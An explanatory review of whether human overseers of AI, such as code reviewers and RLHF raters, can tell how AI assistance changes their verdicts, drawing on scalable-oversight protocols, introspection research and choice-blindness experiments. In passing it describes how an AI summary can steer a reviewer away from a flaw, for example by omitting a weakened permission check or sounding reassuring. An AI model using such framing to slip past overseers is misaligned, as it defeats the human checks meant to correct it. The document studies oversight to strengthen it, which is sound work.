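# Can human overseers tell how AI assistance is changing their judgement?

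## What would an overseer have to know to report an AI assistant's influence?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law require it. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. An overseer is a person who judges an AI system's output or conduct, and whose verdict is used to train, correct or approve it. Overseers include a programmer who decides whether AI-written code may enter a product and a paid rater who picks the better of two chatbot replies.

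Overseers increasingly use AI assistance, meaning any answers, arguments, critiques, summaries, drafts or analysis that an AI system gives them while they judge. This assistance can change what they conclude, but they may not be able to tell how. This matters in practice because the easiest way to find out how the assistance is working is to ask them.

### Why people check AI with help from AI

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says human supervision scales badly because an AI agent may act faster than a person can review its work, or may operate outside the reviewer's expertise.

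Software development shows the problem of speed most clearly. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. The three researchers argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that colleagues increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world".

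One response is to hand part of the checking to AI. Anthropic runs an automated reviewer, built on its model Claude, on all proposed code changes, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored that survey, so the figure deserves some caution. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at one large software company, which found no correlation between using AI review and having less difficulty keeping up with the volume of proposed changes.

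The problem of expertise is the older concern in AI safety research. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge well unaided. Researchers call each method a protocol because it sets who gives what information to whom before the overseer decides.

### The main protocols

Overseers' verdicts matter so much because they are used to train models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's outputs and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the second one scores highly. If something sways the people making the comparisons, it also affects how the trained model behaves.

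In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, often a person, decides between them. The judge weighs the arguments and does not have to solve the underlying task. Debate works only if truthful arguments are systematically more persuasive to the judge, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that human biases may prevent this. Debate can also produce the labels used to train a stronger model, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares it with other protocols for this purpose.

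Consultancy began as a baseline for debate. A single AI system argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. In the standard experiment, researchers assign it the wrong answer half the time. In a variant called open consultancy, the system chooses which answer to defend.

In critique, a model points out flaws in an output, and the overseer reads its comments alongside that output. The idea is that a person who could not find an error alone may still recognise it once the model points it out. The critic may be the same model that produced the output.

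Sandwiching is a way of testing the other methods. Non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do about some subject. Researchers then score the non-experts against correct answers from experts, who do not help during the test.

Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a frontier laboratory uses scalable oversight protocols in production. In everyday assisted oversight, a person instead reads one model's answer, asks it some questions and decides whether to accept the answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that this exchange has the structure of consultancy. In the experiments they review, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time.

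### The verdict that never happened

The influence of AI assistance is the difference between the judgement a person made with the help and the one the same person would have made without it. Write Y(1) for the verdict with assistance and Y(0) for the verdict without it. Influence is then

Y(1) − Y(0).

If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, influence is +1 when the help turned a rejection into an approval, −1 when it turned an approval into a rejection, and 0 when it made no difference. For a score or a probability, influence can take any value on the scale.

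The notation comes from the statistics of cause and effect. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) defines the effect of a treatment on a unit, such as a patient or a pupil, as the difference between the unit's potential responses with the treatment and with an alternative. Nobody can observe both responses on the same unit, which Holland called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applies the same scheme to human decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation.

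Suppose a reviewer has to approve or reject a change to a program. She reads an AI-written summary that describes the change as tidying old code without affecting behaviour. She looks at two of the nine altered files, finds nothing wrong and approves the change.

Suppose she has perfect access to her own present thoughts. She knows that she believes the change is harmless, that she is about 90% sure, and that the belief rests partly on the summary and partly on the two files. She still does not know what she would have decided without the summary. She might have read all nine files, found them harmless and approved anyway, in which case the summary did not change her verdict. Or she might have opened the seventh file first, noticed a weakened permission check and rejected the change. She cannot find out which by examining her thoughts, because the answer depends on what she would have read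 and noticed in a review that never took place.

This limit is separate from any weakness of introspection, which means finding out about one's own mental states from the inside. Psychologists dispute how good introspection is, but even perfect introspection would give the reviewer only Y(1) and the thoughts that led to it. To report influence, she also has to infer Y(0). She may do that quite well. If she knows that she always reads every file when she has no summary, and that she rarely misses a weakened permission check, she has good grounds for a guess. She would then be relying on knowledge of her habits and of the code, much as a colleague would when guessing about her.

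She could also have written down a verdict before opening the summary. By Holland's reasoning, she could treat that verdict as Y(0) if her response is stable over time and the first measurement does not disturb the second. In his example, someone who flicks a switch and sees the room light up feels sure how the light behaves with the switch on and off, but would be less sure if the light had been flickering beforehand. A reviewer who has already committed herself to a verdict may read the summary differently from one who has not, so the second condition can fail here. Even if both conditions hold, she learns of the summary's influence from a written record rather than from introspection.

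Holland adds that an effect is always relative to some alternative, and "without assistance" can mean several things. Without the AI's summary, the reviewer might have had the same ten minutes, a whole afternoon, or a summary by a human colleague. In a team that cannot keep up with its AI agents, the realistic alternative may be no review at all. An overseer who reports that the help "made no difference" has picked one of these comparisons without saying which, and a second overseer may have picked another.

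### Four kinds of self-report

A self-report is what an overseer says about their own judgement. It can answer four different questions, and the overseer could be right about any one of them but wrong about the rest.

An overseer would first have to know why she reached her verdict. The reasons she gives are claims about what caused it, and an earlier sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues shows how such claims can mislead. People working with a language model did better on difficult questions than either did alone, and the participants described strategies such as cross-examining the model. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who went beyond one turn of conversation were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that participants may have succeeded partly through a simpler habit of answering for themselves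 when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's answer because the model gave it. The pattern does not prove this, since participants may have asked more about the questions they found hardest. But the strategies they described, though plausible, do not settle why they did better.

A reviewer who says she is 90% sure is estimating how likely her verdict is to be correct, not how much the assistant influenced it. A tester who knows the right answers can score that estimate without knowing how she reached it. She could be that confident whether the assistant influenced her a lot or not at all. Assistance can also raise confidence by itself. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people read answers by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and then checked them through online research. They grew more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

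Overseers can also say how useful the help felt, which product surveys tend to ask, but the answer may reflect saved time or easy reading. For example, a summary can save a reviewer half an hour without influencing her verdict. Participants in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on personalised AI advice, could voice scepticism about parts of an AI-generated argument while its overall presentation still influenced them. An overseer's poor opinion of the help therefore doesn't establish that she judged independently of it.

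Only an estimate of influence directly addresses Y(0), because the reviewer has to judge whether she would have decided differently without the summary and how far it moved her. Researchers and managers often use one of the other three answers instead. A reviewer who can list good reasons, feels sure and found the tool a little annoying will look independent on all three, even though the summary may have determined her decision.

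### Three ways to misreport influence

An overseer may fail to notice an influence. The reviewer says that she would have approved the change anyway, when she would have rejected it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a classic review of the psychology of self-knowledge, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe several ways this could happen. People may be unaware of what influenced them, unaware of their own response to it, or aware of both but not of the link between them. Nisbett and Wilson also distinguish knowing one's present evaluation from knowing that it has changed. The reviewer knows that she now considers the code safe, but she may not remember that she was uneasy about it before she read the summary.

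An overseer may instead notice the influence but misjudge its size. For example, she may believe that the assistant's summary raised her confidence from 70% to 90%, when she actually started at 30%. If she then tries to compensate, she may correct by too little or too much.

Or she may attribute the influence to the wrong source. She remembers losing her doubts and thinks it was because the automated tests all passed. In fact, the summary's description of those tests as thorough reassured her. If someone later asks her to double-check whatever convinced her, she will rerun the tests and not check the summary.

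People can overstate or understate the size of an influence, and hindsight is one reason they overstate it. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, expect experts who look back at an AI-assisted mistake to be confident, wrongly, that they would not have made it on their own. They cite a malpractice case from before AI assistance, in which a radiologist had missed a cancer. The defence argued that other radiologists could claim to see the cancer on the original image only because they now knew where it was, but the plaintiff won more than $800,000. An overseer who reconstructs Y(0) after learning the right answer faces the same difficulty, and will tend to blame the assistant for errors that would have happened without it.

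### Influence and error

Assistance is meant to change judgement, so influence is not in itself an error. If an overseer's judgement with assistance, Y(1), always equalled their judgement without it, Y(0), the assistant might save time but could never correct a mistake. Gaube and colleagues describe the most demanding form of effective oversight as overriding a system's wrong outputs while trusting its sound ones.

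Separating the two requires knowing the correct verdict as well as Y(1) and Y(0). Lehner and Yeo call a good decision due to the AI a counterfactual hit, and a bad decision due to the AI a counterfactual miss. They illustrate this with invented but plausible figures for clinicians who look for cancer on medical images. The figures below are grouped by whether each verdict was right.

| Verdict without AI | Verdict with AI | Share of cases |
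|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 68.5% |
| Wrong | Right (counterfactual hit) | 11.5% |
| Right | Wrong (counterfactual miss) | 8.0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12.0% |

In the example, the AI raises clinicians' accuracy modestly, from 76.5% to 80%, but it changes nearly one in five of their verdicts, and about two in five of those changes are for the worse. Average influence would reveal almost none of this, because changes in one direction nearly cancel changes in the other. The clinicians diagnose cancer in 32.5% of cases without the AI and in 32% with it. A clinician who felt that the tool hardly affected her would be right about her overall rate of diagnosis, but the tool would have changed her verdict on many patients.

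A tool can change real decisions without improving them. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge saw a risk-scoring tool's recommendation. The tool is a fixed formula based on age and criminal history, far simpler than a language model. When judges saw the recommendation, their decisions matched it about 5.6 percentage points more often but classified defendants no more accurately.

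An overseer must therefore be able to tell good influence from bad, which she cannot do from the size of the influence alone. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence of both kinds. Critiques written by a model helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, while a model's explanations in a fact-checking task made people faster but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers. In both cases, people had read something that seemed to make the matter clearer.

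In a sandwiching test, the experts' answers would distinguish one kind of influence from the other. In real scalable oversight nobody has such answers, which is why the overseer needed help, so she has to rely on indirect signs. One proposed sign is whether the help made the output easier to verify. For example, a summary that names the line where a permission check changed lets the reviewer read that line herself, while one that only describes the change as harmless gives her nothing specific to check. The sign is imperfect, because a summary can point her to a sound line and away from the faulty one.

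## Do people know what caused their judgements?

Social scientists have long asked people why they bought a detergent, left a marriage or backed a candidate. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that the answers are often wrong, and that even the right ones do not come from introspection. Psychologists have disputed the argument ever since. A large 2025 experiment on everyday choices found that people knew far more about their own decisions than Nisbett and Wilson's account suggests.

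### Products and processes

Nisbett and Wilson claimed that people are aware of the results of their thinking but have little or no access to the processes behind them. Most people can give their mother's maiden name at once, for example, but cannot say how they found it in memory. Many psychologists in the 1970s already accepted this about memory and perception. Nisbett and Wilson extended the claim to evaluation, choice and problem-solving, where people give reasons fluently and feel sure of them. They did not deny that people have private knowledge of themselves, including what they are attending to, feeling and planning.

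Their best-known evidence comes from an experiment presented as a consumer survey. 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality and explained why. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it. Some of them were right, since about a quarter of people would have picked the right-most pair by chance, but position must have influenced some of the others.

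Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Some participants had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint Maier had shown to be useless. All of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

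People also sometimes think something affected their judgement when it apparently did not. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one rating.

If people do not observe the causes of their judgements, they must explain them some other way. Nisbett and Wilson propose that they look for a plausible cause, using theories they share with others in their culture. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that none of his enemies had been there. This can produce correct explanations, because shared theories are often right. It can also lead to confabulation, which means sincerely giving a reason that was not the cause. For example, someone might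 say they thought a stocking was well made because of its weave, even if its place on the table had influenced them, because its place does not seem a plausible reason.

The two psychologists acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also acknowledged that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies could not show that people are never accurate about what influences them.

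### The observer test

If people explain their own judgements with shared theories, then outsiders who only hear the situation described should give much the same explanations, with the same mistakes. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers independently varied whether, in the file, the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk and had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her.

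Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and then reported how each fact had influenced each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how much someone's good looks would affect their liking for her. The table gives correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

| Rating | Participants' reports compared with true effects | Participants' reports compared with observers' answers |
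|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, a trait their culture has clear rules for judging. Observers did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three ratings, participants' reports barely matched the true effects but still resembled the observers' answers.

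Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a person's report demonstrates awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's, so being correct is not enough. By this standard, an overseer who correctly says that a failed test made her reject a change has not demonstrated awareness, because anyone would have guessed the same. Her report is still useful. But if she bases such reports on a general theory of why reviewers reject code, they will be wrong whenever the theory does not fit her case, and she may feel just as sure of them.

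### Were the tests fair?

Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that no evidence could refute the thesis as Nisbett and Wilson had stated it. When a participant correctly identifies a cause, Nisbett and Wilson can always say that the participant used a theory that happened to be right. Smith and Miller added that Nisbett and Wilson never define the processes they say people cannot report, and that they define causes in a way that gives participants no access to them.

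The complaint about causes matters most for oversight. In the applicant study, the effect of the spilled coffee is the difference in average rating between people who read about it and people who did not, and each participant was in only one of those groups. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, likewise argue that people cannot remember why they behaved differently from those in another condition, because they never made that comparison. Overseers who report an AI assistant's influence have the same problem, because they never judged the case without it. Some of Nisbett and Wilson's results may therefore not be failures of introspection, but that gives no reason to trust overseers' reports of influence.

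Smith and Miller also criticised the statistics in several of the studies. They reanalysed the applicant study and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes. Each published correlation rests on averages for only five facts, and with five points a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual test. A figure near zero is therefore weak evidence that participants lacked insight. Averages can also hide what individuals know. If half the readers liked the applicant more for spilling her coffee and half liked her less, and all of them knew it, the averages would show neither the effect nor the insight.

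Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that the observer test cannot settle whether participants have access to their own minds. A participant may remember a cause that an observer guesses correctly, so similar answers do not prove that both were guessing. Adair and Spinner also thought that participants' answers might reflect what they believed the experimenters wanted.

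Ericsson and Simon explained when to trust what people say about their thinking. In their model, people can report information they attended to if it is still in short-term memory or if a specific question helps them retrieve it. If asked about information they never attended to, they have to infer an answer. The best reports come from people who think aloud as they work, or who say immediately afterwards what went through their minds. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, people stated their rule on each trial, and they put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

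Many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's review were far from this ideal. In one experiment, people took a dummy pill before a series of electric shocks, and the experimenters told some of them it would cause palpitations and trembling. These people tolerated four times as much current, apparently because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. The experimenter then asked them why they had taken more shock than average. They could not have remembered the answer, since they had not been thinking about the average. Ericsson and Simon also point to an overlooked result in Maier's experiment. Everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported the hint, and those who did not report it said the idea had come all at once.

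Ericsson and Simon say they have no difficulty reconciling Nisbett and Wilson's findings with their own model. In both accounts, people who did not attend to an influence will answer questions about it by inference, and may be wrong. The accounts differ on how often this happens and whether better questions could prevent it.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that weak tests have made people look less aware than they are. They think a test of awareness should be reliable and prompt, give people good cues for recall, and ask about the information that actually drove the decision. In their view, the stocking study fails the last requirement, because Nisbett and Wilson could not assume that position itself caused the choice just because the two were correlated. Nisbett and Wilson give this objection some support by suggesting that shoppers might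 look from left to right and hold off choosing until they have seen the later pairs. If so, the cause was a habit of waiting, and the interviewers asked about the wrong thing. But a shopper who thought her pair had won on quality would still have been mistaken, because the pairs were identical.

Not everyone accepted Newell and Shanks's wider conclusion. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that evidence of unconscious influence is only as good as the measure of awareness, but thought that Newell and Shanks had understated that evidence. Uhlmann, in *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*, discussed a problem that remains even with better measures: failing to detect awareness of an influence is weak evidence that the influence was unconscious.

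More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study by confusing a mental process with its causes. On this view, introspection could tell a shopper that she is comparing two pairs and leaning towards one, but it was never meant to tell her what made her lean that way. The article also argues that sceptics treat reasoning and retrospection as introspection. This may answer the stocking study's challenge to introspection, but overseers and their managers need to know what caused the overseers' judgements.

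### Choosing homes and films

In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson and colleagues (2006) say that the experimental debate over Nisbett and Wilson soon came to a standstill. They turned to choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that a choice presented as theirs is not the one they made. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) returned to Nisbett and Wilson's question with better statistical tools. Their five studies included 1,144 people in the United States, of whom 723 made choices and 421 acted as observers.

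Each decider made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described the options on nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Deciders had to wait seven seconds before each choice. The researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't say they would have to report it. Afterwards, deciders rated how much each attribute had mattered to them.

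The researchers compared these ratings with weights that they estimated from the choices. In the standard model, a person gives each option a value

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

where each x is the option's score on an attribute and each w is the weight that the person puts on that attribute. The estimated weights are those that best predict the person's 100 choices. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone chose in this way. Morris and colleagues also allowed for shortcuts, such as choosing on one attribute alone or giving every relevant attribute the same weight, and found that only 40% of people used the full calculation.

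They then correlated each person's nine reported weights with the nine estimated ones. The table shows the average correlations.

| Choices | All deciders | Without single-attribute deciders | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same choices for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | about 0.63 |
| Homes, new choices for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | not tested |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | about 0.32 |

People who relied on a single attribute raise these averages. Someone who always chooses the larger home has a weight of 1 on size and 0 on everything else, so she only has to name size to get a perfect correlation. About half of those choosing homes did something like this, compared with 15% of those choosing films. Removing these people lowers the averages only slightly, and the rest still do much better on homes than on films. A different measure, which pools everyone's weights into one analysis, falls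 further, from 0.65 to 0.44 in the first homes study.

People could also score well just by knowing which attributes they had ignored, so Morris and colleagues repeated the analysis with only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes. The average correlations were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified exactly which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

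The observers had far more information than those in Nisbett and Bellows's study. Each saw all of one decider's choices and earned a bonus for judging that person's weights accurately. Deciders earned no such bonus and still did better, so they passed a harder version of the test that Nisbett and Wilson had set. They may still have relied on past experience rather than introspection. For example, a decider may already know that she hates small homes, which an observer could not know. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

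The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. But the participants' own accuracy varied greatly, from near perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about how well they felt they understood themselves did not predict it. An overseer's feeling that she understands herself is therefore poor evidence that she knows what caused her judgements.

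### Choosing schools

*Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) used a similar method and found less self-knowledge. Participants made 14 choices, each between three imaginary high schools described on seven attributes, such as graduation rate and average test score. They then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. In the first study, of 191 adults including 78 parents, the average correlation between stated and estimated weights was 0.52. Across four studies, one limited to parents of high-school-aged children, the averages ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. In 16% to 21% of decisions, the stated and estimated weights pointed to different schools.

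Some of the gap between the two sets of results comes from measurement, because 14 choices give a less accurate estimate of a person's weights than 100 do. When Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who followed their stated weights exactly, the average correlation was still only 0.79. Real participants reached about two-thirds of this realistic maximum.

The two teams also correlated different things. Morris and colleagues tested whether each person knew which attributes mattered most to them. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and tested whether participants who reported giving it more weight also gave it more weight in their choices than other participants did. A mother may know that graduation rates matter more to her than test scores without knowing whether they matter more to her than to other parents. Even allowing for these differences, 0.52 is well short of 0.79, and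 participants had all seven attributes in front of them each time they chose.

### What separates good reports from bad ones

The two bodies of evidence may be compatible because they concern different kinds of influence. People may report accurately on attributes that they see listed, attend to and use over many choices, but poorly on influences they do not regard as reasons, such as position, order, wording and source.

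Much of the older evidence also suggests that people often don't know what influenced their judgements. Nisbett and Wilson found only two areas of research in which people had reported such influences with some accuracy. One was research on clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, whose training had taught them which indicators should count. People consistently deny that the number of other bystanders affects whether they help someone in distress, although experiments show that it does. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be especially likely to miss the effects of position and order, because it seems outrageous that such things could affect a judgement of quality.

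The design of the newer experiments explains why they do not contradict this. Morris and colleagues shuffled the order of the attributes and of the two options. If a decider slightly preferred whichever home appeared on the left, shuffling would turn that preference into noise, and she could still report her nine weights correctly. The experiment shows that people can know how much weight they gave their reasons, but it did not test whether they knew of anything else that swayed them. Morris and colleagues suggest a further experiment to test this, using subtle visual cues known to shift choices.

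The suggestion needs some qualification, because the results on schools show that a list of attributes does not guarantee an accurate report, and direct questions about a possible influence can mislead people into accepting it. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later named the first detergent that came to mind. On average, pairs like this doubled how often people gave the target word ("Tide" for this pair), from 10% to 20%. Almost nobody mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers, but when asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. For some target words, many more people claimed an influence than the pairs could have affected. An overseer who answers "yes" when someone asks whether the AI summary swayed her may likewise be judging whether that is plausible.

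Repetition also has mixed effects. Over 100 choices, a person can settle on a rule and remember it. But Ericsson and Simon warn that steps repeated often enough become automatic, and people then leave them out of their reports. Morris and colleagues also asked about a general policy rather than any one decision. A person may know that she usually puts size first without knowing why she chose a particular home.

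None of these experiments compares reasons with other influences while also measuring how much weight each person gave to each factor and using well-informed observers. Nisbett and Bellows came closest. Their participants reported how much they were influenced by the applicant's academic record and by expecting to meet the applicant, but Nisbett and Bellows analysed only averages. The distinction between reasons and other influences explains the results of separate studies well, but it still needs a direct test.

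### Which kind of influence is AI assistance?

Some of what an AI assistant provides is like the attributes of a home, in that a person can consider it and treat it as a reason. For example, a reviewer can do this with a claim in a summary that a change does not affect the program's behaviour. If she judges many similar changes against the same checklist, she may be able to say fairly accurately how much such claims influence her judgement.

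Other features of the summary are more like the position of the stockings. It may mention some files first, sound confident or run to a reassuring length, and few reviewers would give any of these as a reason for approving the change. The summary may also leave something out, and Nisbett and Wilson expected people to overlook the influence of things that did not happen, because an absence is less noticeable than an event. A reviewer who never learns that a permission check has changed is unlikely to mention the omission when she explains her verdict.

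An assistant can also influence what an overseer attends to. By Ericsson and Simon's account, the reviewer should be able to describe the two files she read and what reassured her about them. Her description could be entirely accurate even if the summary's main effect was to make her open those two files and not the other seven.

A reviewer may or may not report that the source of the advice influenced her. She defers when she adopts the AI system's answer because the system gave it. If she considers "the model is usually right about this" a good reason, she could report her deference as easily as a preference for large homes. If her job is to judge independently, she is less likely to think of deference as one of her reasons, and may be embarrassed to admit it if she does notice.

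Most oversight also lacks the conditions that helped Morris and colleagues' participants. They chose 100 times, according to taste, from a table that listed every relevant attribute. A paid rater who scores hundreds of chatbot replies against the same short list of criteria works in fairly similar conditions. A programmer who reads one AI-written summary of an unfamiliar code change is closer to the shopper looking at stockings, except that the summary also gives her plausible reasons for her choice.

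## Do people notice when a choice they made is swapped?

Nisbett and Wilson could tell from averages that position had influenced some of their shoppers, but they couldn't tell which ones. Choice blindness experiments can test an individual's explanation. The experimenter secretly replaces the option a person chose with the one they rejected, then asks why they chose it. If the person names a feature that only the rejected option has, that feature cannot be the reason for their original choice.

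### Two photographs and a hidden card

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) introduced the method in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*. Participants looked at two photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter laid both photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table and, on some trials, asked why they had picked it. Participants held the photograph while they answered.

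Each of the 120 participants made 15 such choices. On three of them, the experimenter secretly gave participants the face they had just rejected. He had hidden a second card, showing the other face, behind each photograph, and he slid this card across and covered the original with his sleeve. Participants explained these three choices and, for comparison, three choices without a swap.

Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) during the task. The researchers also counted a swap as detected if the participant mentioned it in an interview afterwards, which brought the total to no more than 26%. Even 26% is an overestimate, because people who catch one swap start looking for others. The rate was lower when the researchers discarded every trial after a participant's first detection.

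Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair of faces, some had five, and others had unlimited time. Unlimited time helped, but even with it, people choosing between dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27% of swaps at the time. Across the whole experiment, participants noticed swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones.

Participants overestimated their ability to notice a swap. Of those who had reported no swaps, 84% said they would notice if one happened, according to a 2006 exchange between Johansson's group and two critics.

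### Reasons for choices they never made

Three raters scored the reasons for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap, and found no difference between real and swapped choices. Some of the reasons were certainly confabulated. One participant who had chosen a blonde woman was shown a dark-haired woman instead, and said he had picked her for her dark hair. Other reasons must have been true memories of the original choice. Someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman, for example, said he had chosen her because she smiled. Many reasons would have suited either face. Participants who failed to report a swap were therefore not necessarily confabulating.

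In 2006, Johansson and four colleagues looked for subtler differences between explanations of real and swapped choices. They collected 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones from 80 new participants, and encouraged some of them to talk for a full minute. They then compared more than 30 features of the language, including hedges, pauses, laughter and patterns of pronouns that software uses to spot lies. The only differences were in the longer explanations, where people used slightly more nouns and more positive adjectives when they explained real choices. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 data, and neither was large enough to be convincing after so many comparisons. The same kinds of analysis found more than 20 differences between men's and women's explanations, so they were sensitive enough to detect some differences.

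This similarity has at least two possible explanations. People may make up reasons for their real choices too, or they may usually report their true reasons but be able to invent equally convincing ones when they need to. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The researchers claimed only that introspection about some decisions may sometimes be confabulation.

### From faces to politics

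In the same exchange, the psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected that few people care deeply which stranger's face is prettier. They suggested testing moral decisions, which they expected to be harder to manipulate.

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested whether people notice when their stated moral views are reversed. Participants rated their agreement with moral statements on a paper form, then discussed some of their ratings with an experimenter. By then, a trick with the form had reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged, so someone who had agreed with a principle now appeared to have agreed with its opposite. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original view.

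People detected these reversals more often than swapped faces. They immediately caught about a third of the reversed general principles and nearly half of the reversed statements on current issues. They still missed 31% of the reversals where they had given the strongest possible rating, and those who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at detecting reversals than anyone else.

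A swap can also change what people later say they want. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers to a political survey during a close Swedish election campaign, so that the answers appeared to favour the opposing coalition. Participants detected at most 22% of the altered answers, and some changed how they intended to vote. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), a similar study in Argentina, found no such change in voting intentions.

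In 2018, Strandberg and colleagues gave participants false reports of their own political views and tested how long any change in attitude lasted. Participants accepted about half of the false reports. Their attitudes then moved towards the reported views, and the shift was still there a week later. It was larger among those who had explained the reported view than among those who had only acknowledged it, so asking people to justify a judgement can alter it.

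### Fifty people rating chatbot replies

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, March 2026) applied the method to RLHF. Fifty people, paid through the research recruitment site Prolific, each picked the better reply in 20 pairs of chatbot replies. The pairs were fixed and came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic built to train helpful and harmless assistants.

Participants explained ten of these choices on a separate page, which showed only one reply, labelled as the one they had chosen. In four of the ten cases, it was the reply they had rejected. The page did not identify the reply as A or B, and participants could not compare the two replies again.

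Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 pointed out none. The other 11 pointed out 18 of their 44 swaps, or about two in five. Because detection was concentrated in this minority, Wu's margin of error, from about 6% to 14%, is too narrow. It treats the swaps as 200 independent tests, but each person met four.

The justifications fell into three types, besides those that pointed out the swap.

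| What the participant wrote | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said this was not the reply they had selected | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that match the swapped reply | 42 | 21% |
| Gave reasons that match their original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave generic praise that could fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

Confabulation is clearest when a participant's reasons match the swapped reply. One participant compared two replies about why Lucifer is known as the "morning star" and chose the one that explained the link with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and sun. The participant praised this reply as "specific and accurate" and cited its claim about brightness.

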